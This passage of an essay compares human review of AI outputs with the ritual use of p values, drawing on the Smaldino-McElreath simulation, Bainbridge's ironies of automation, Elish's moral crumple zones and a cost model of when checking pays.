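Labs can publish only positive results. Putting three levels of effort into these formulas gives the following output over 1,000 steps:

| Effort | Studies | False alarm rate | Papers published | Share of papers that are false |
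|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 625 | 5% | 78 | 36% |
| 15 | 765 | 20% | 199 | 69% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 67% | 680 | 88% |

All labs start at an effort of 75. After each step, the program picks ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then picks ten at random again, and the one with the most credit for publications founds a new lab. The new lab inherits its parent's effort, occasionally with a small random change. Over a million steps, average effort falls to about the minimum and most published findings are false.

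Smaldino and McElreath then tried to stop this with replication. Labs could publish every attempt to repeat a finding, and a lab whose finding failed lost 100 times what the paper had earned. Effort still fell to the minimum, only more slowly, even when half of all studies were replications. With enough replication, careful labs did better on average than careless ones, but some careless labs were never caught. Those labs had the longest publication lists and therefore the most successors.

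*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports an independent rebuild of the model from its written description. The rebuild exposed a programming error that had stopped each lab's own replication rate from affecting what the lab did. Because replications are always publishable, they become more common in the corrected version while effort falls, until nearly every study is a careless replication. By then effort is so low that careless new research brings greater rewards, and labs go back to it. Kohrt and colleagues doubt that a simple code review would have caught the error.

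The result depends on its assumptions, especially that negative findings bring no reward. *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens, 2019) later reported that changing what journals publish and how funders award grants can hold back the decline.

Real studies had low power for a long time, as the theory predicts. Across 44 reviews of published research from 1960 to 2011, Smaldino and McElreath found an average power of 24% for small effects, with no upward trend. Sample sizes in psychology have grown since then, so either the rewards have changed or selection is weaker than in the model.

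Light review of AI outputs could spread in the same way if managers promote whoever finishes most and new staff copy the people who get promoted. This would take years, because it depends on staff turnover. Engineers at the software company that told them to double their merged pull requests did so in ten months. That is too quick for selection, and a simpler explanation is that they responded to the target.

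### Supervisors who lose practice and take the blame

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes operators who watch an automatic industrial plant and take over when it fails. They then need more skill than usual, because something unusual has gone wrong, but they have had little practice. They also don't know what the plant has been doing. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing. Bainbridge noted a concern that automated plants were relying on people who had learned the job manually, and that later generations wouldn't have those skills.

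After about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where very little happens. Managers traditionally dealt with this by making operators keep a log, but Bainbridge observed that "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". A company that makes reviewers type a comment with every approval may run into the same problem.

She also thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often just to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planted errors carry some of that risk, though a tester can reduce it by telling reviewers afterwards which errors were planted.

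If lost practice explains weak review, reviewers who learned their job without AI should catch more faults than equally experienced colleagues who always had it. Every reviewer's catch rate should also fall the longer they go without doing the work unaided. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies linking sustained AI use to weaker critical thinking and vigilance, but a direct test would have to compare catch rates. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but that Bainbridge's ironies remained.

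Bainbridge's point about attention can explain why Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in a session, but loss of skill can't. Loss of skill also explains little about significance testing, because most psychologists never had the skill.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) suggests why an organisation might keep a supervisor who can't do much. It examines well-known accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person who had limited control over the system absorbs the blame for its failure. According to a summary from EPIC, an ethnographers' organisation, this protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, and it can happen unintentionally.

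This theory predicts that after a failure, an organisation will punish the reviewer and leave the system and the workload as they were. A powerless reviewer would give managers and developers little protection if courts and employers usually blamed them instead of the reviewer. Whether the theory fits a case depends on how much control the reviewer had. The lawyers who filed invented citations could have looked the cases up in minutes, so fining them was an ordinary way to hold them responsible. Polish job-centre staff whose managers forbade them to override the computer come much closer to Elish's idea.

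### When it pays not to look

A reviewer may also have a good reason to skip the check, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out about people who intend to be careful but feel that the consequences of a missed defect are remote. Lijo works out when this is rational by treating a check as a search. In his example, finding a fault takes five minutes on average if there is one to find. Repairing it takes another ten minutes, while a missed fault costs somebody 600 minutes later, so catching one saves 590. If a share *q* of drafts is faulty, the first minute of checking has about a *q* ÷ 5 chance of finding a fault. It is worth spending only if

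q × 590 ÷ 5 > 1, which means q > 0.85%

Above that threshold, the best time to spend is 5 × ln(q ÷ 0.85%) minutes.

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Best checking time | Catch rate | Faulty drafts let through, as a share of all drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 minutes | 96% | 0.85% |
| 5% | 8.9 minutes | 83% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 1% | 0.8 minutes | 15% | 0.85% |
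| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

So a reviewer who catches only 15% of faults could be using their time well. Until faults become rarer than the threshold, a better AI system saves the reviewer time but doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through.

The problem starts when someone else bears the consequences of missed faults. Suppose the reviewer bears only 60 of the 600 minutes. The reviewer's threshold is then 5 ÷ (60 − 10), or 10%. If 5% of drafts are faulty, a reviewer who approves them unread loses an average of 3 minutes per draft to later trouble, but would spend about 10 minutes in all with the nine-minute check. The organisation loses an average of 30 minutes on each unread draft and about 14 on each checked one. Skipping the check therefore saves the reviewer about 7 minutes per draft and loses the organisation about 16.

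Reviewers can also misjudge the risk. In Lijo's example, when faults are common, a reviewer who underestimates their frequency tenfold wastes about 33 minutes per draft, counting the later damage from missed faults, while one who overestimates it tenfold wastes about 7. Anyone unsure how good a system is should therefore lean towards distrust.

If reviewers reason like this, they should check more when mistakes matter more, and the puzzle solvers who were offered a bonus for right answers did reject more of the chatbot's wrong ones. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described much the same reasoning: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." But other participants had begun checking less without noticing at the time, which looks more like a gradual lapse than a deliberate choice.

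Replacing people with software doesn't remove the problem. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-written briefs, each with nine figures, against company filings. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the reviewer tended to check everything or nothing, switching at about the point where checking became worthwhile. When the prompt made errors seem ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none.

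### Whether p values are a good comparison

People run significance tests and approve AI outputs so often that they give each one little thought. Both also leave a mark that doesn't show others how much work went into it. An asterisk beside a result looks the same whether the researcher ran one planned test or twenty, and "approved" looks the same whether the reviewer spent an hour reading the output or a second.

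The penalties are similar too, in that people get into trouble much more often for skipping the step than for doing it badly. An editor could easily see that a paper had no significance test but rarely asked whether its sample was large enough. A company can search its records for code changes that nobody approved, but not for changes that nobody read. The invented court citations are an exception, and only because the other side's lawyers looked for the cases.

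The comparison is weaker where faults are easy to notice. Someone notices the same day when code doesn't run, while a false finding in psychology can stay in textbooks for decades. This is an advantage for AI review, but some faults in AI outputs are also hard to notice. A command that leaks a password may do no visible damage for months, and a person who is wrongly refused benefits may never learn that a computer was involved. Meyer and Rowan would expect a ritual to last in cases like these.

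AI models also improve, whereas nothing comparable made hypotheses in psychology more reliable while psychologists went on testing them badly. In the opening example of the two reviewers, 5% of outputs were faulty and the careful reviewer let 50 faults through in 10,000 outputs. If a better model makes faults in only 0.5% of outputs, a reviewer who reads nothing will also let 50 through. But a company that uses the better model to produce ten times as many outputs will release ten times as many faults.

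Another difference is who controls the check. Psychologists who relied on significance tests also edited the journals, taught the students and sat on the hiring committees, so if a reformer changed one journal, authors could carry on as before elsewhere. Anthropic could measure its check and change the default for most of its subscribers. Most employers have the same power over their own reviewers, but few seem to use it.

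Most psychologists who misread p values believed in the test, whereas many users of AI already doubt the check, and some have switched it off. If reviewers already know that their check is weak, teaching them so may achieve little, and it might do more to tell the managers and patients who rely on their signature.

The history of p values is therefore a poor guide to the future of permission prompts, but a better one to the future of sign-offs in medicine, welfare and research, where mistakes can stay hidden and outsiders want to see a signature.

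### Signing without redoing the thinking

Gorst-Rasmussen himself cites Gigerenzer's null ritual as an example of statistical form without statistical judgement. He imagines a colleague bringing him a complete, suitably hedged analysis from an AI model and asking whether they can state its conclusion. Gorst-Rasmussen didn't plan the analysis and doesn't know how many ways of dividing the data the model tried.

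Suppose the analysis warns readers to interpret the results for certain subgroups with care. A statistician might write that because nobody had planned the subgroups in advance, there were eleven of them, and the test for differences between them had low power. To take responsibility for the AI's warning, the statistician has to redo enough of the work to find those reasons, which uses up the time the AI was meant to save. A statistician who signs without doing so is in Elish's crumple zone, responsible for choices they had no real chance to make differently.

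In his view, the AI can't take over this responsibility. "A model can supply an account, but it cannot owe one," he writes, because it loses nothing if the account is wrong. A user who dislikes its answer can also ask again. The null ritual at least required a person who could be called on to explain how they had used it.

Gorst-Rasmussen accepts the objection that people rely on thermometers without holding them accountable. If a model is right 99% of the time, an organisation can validate it for a particular use and then rely on it like an instrument, so the statistician no longer has to check every answer. But somebody still has to decide whether a new study is similar enough to those in the validation. Suppose one study in twenty is unusual and the model gets only 60% of those right. If it gets 99% of the others right, its overall accuracy is still about 97%, but the unusual studies may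 be the ones that matter most.

He admits that it is convenient for a statistician to conclude that statisticians are still necessary. His standard also doesn't measure how many mistakes a checker catches. A person can reconstruct and honestly defend every choice in an analysis and still miss a mistake that a validated program, which can't be held accountable, might catch. An organisation that needs both accountability and error detection will have to test for each separately.

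### What a formal check is good for

Some criticism of procedure goes too far, because even a check that people perform without thinking can set a minimum standard, as long as some work would fail it. When there is no effect, a researcher who honestly runs one planned test at the 5% level will get a nonsignificant result 95% of the time, however poorly they understand p values. After one psychology journal banned the tests, some of its authors reported differences as findings when they could easily have been due to chance.

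Procedures also leave records, which are useful even when the check itself is bad. A signed analysis plan shows when a company chose which outcome to measure, though it can't prove that the choice was right. Working out that Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim required some record of how many claims they signed and how long it took.

Meyer and Rowan argue that constant inspection lowers morale, and that assuming good faith may sometimes be the most reasonable way to get people's best efforts. If a hospital planted errors in its doctors' work every week, it might catch more mistakes, but some doctors might leave.

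A formal check also names someone as responsible. Gorst-Rasmussen cites research showing that people choose differently when they know they may have to justify their choices. International guidelines for drug trials accordingly require a named statistician. But a named reviewer can do better work only if they have time to read, which Cigna's doctors lacked, and permission to refuse, which some Polish job-centre staff lacked.
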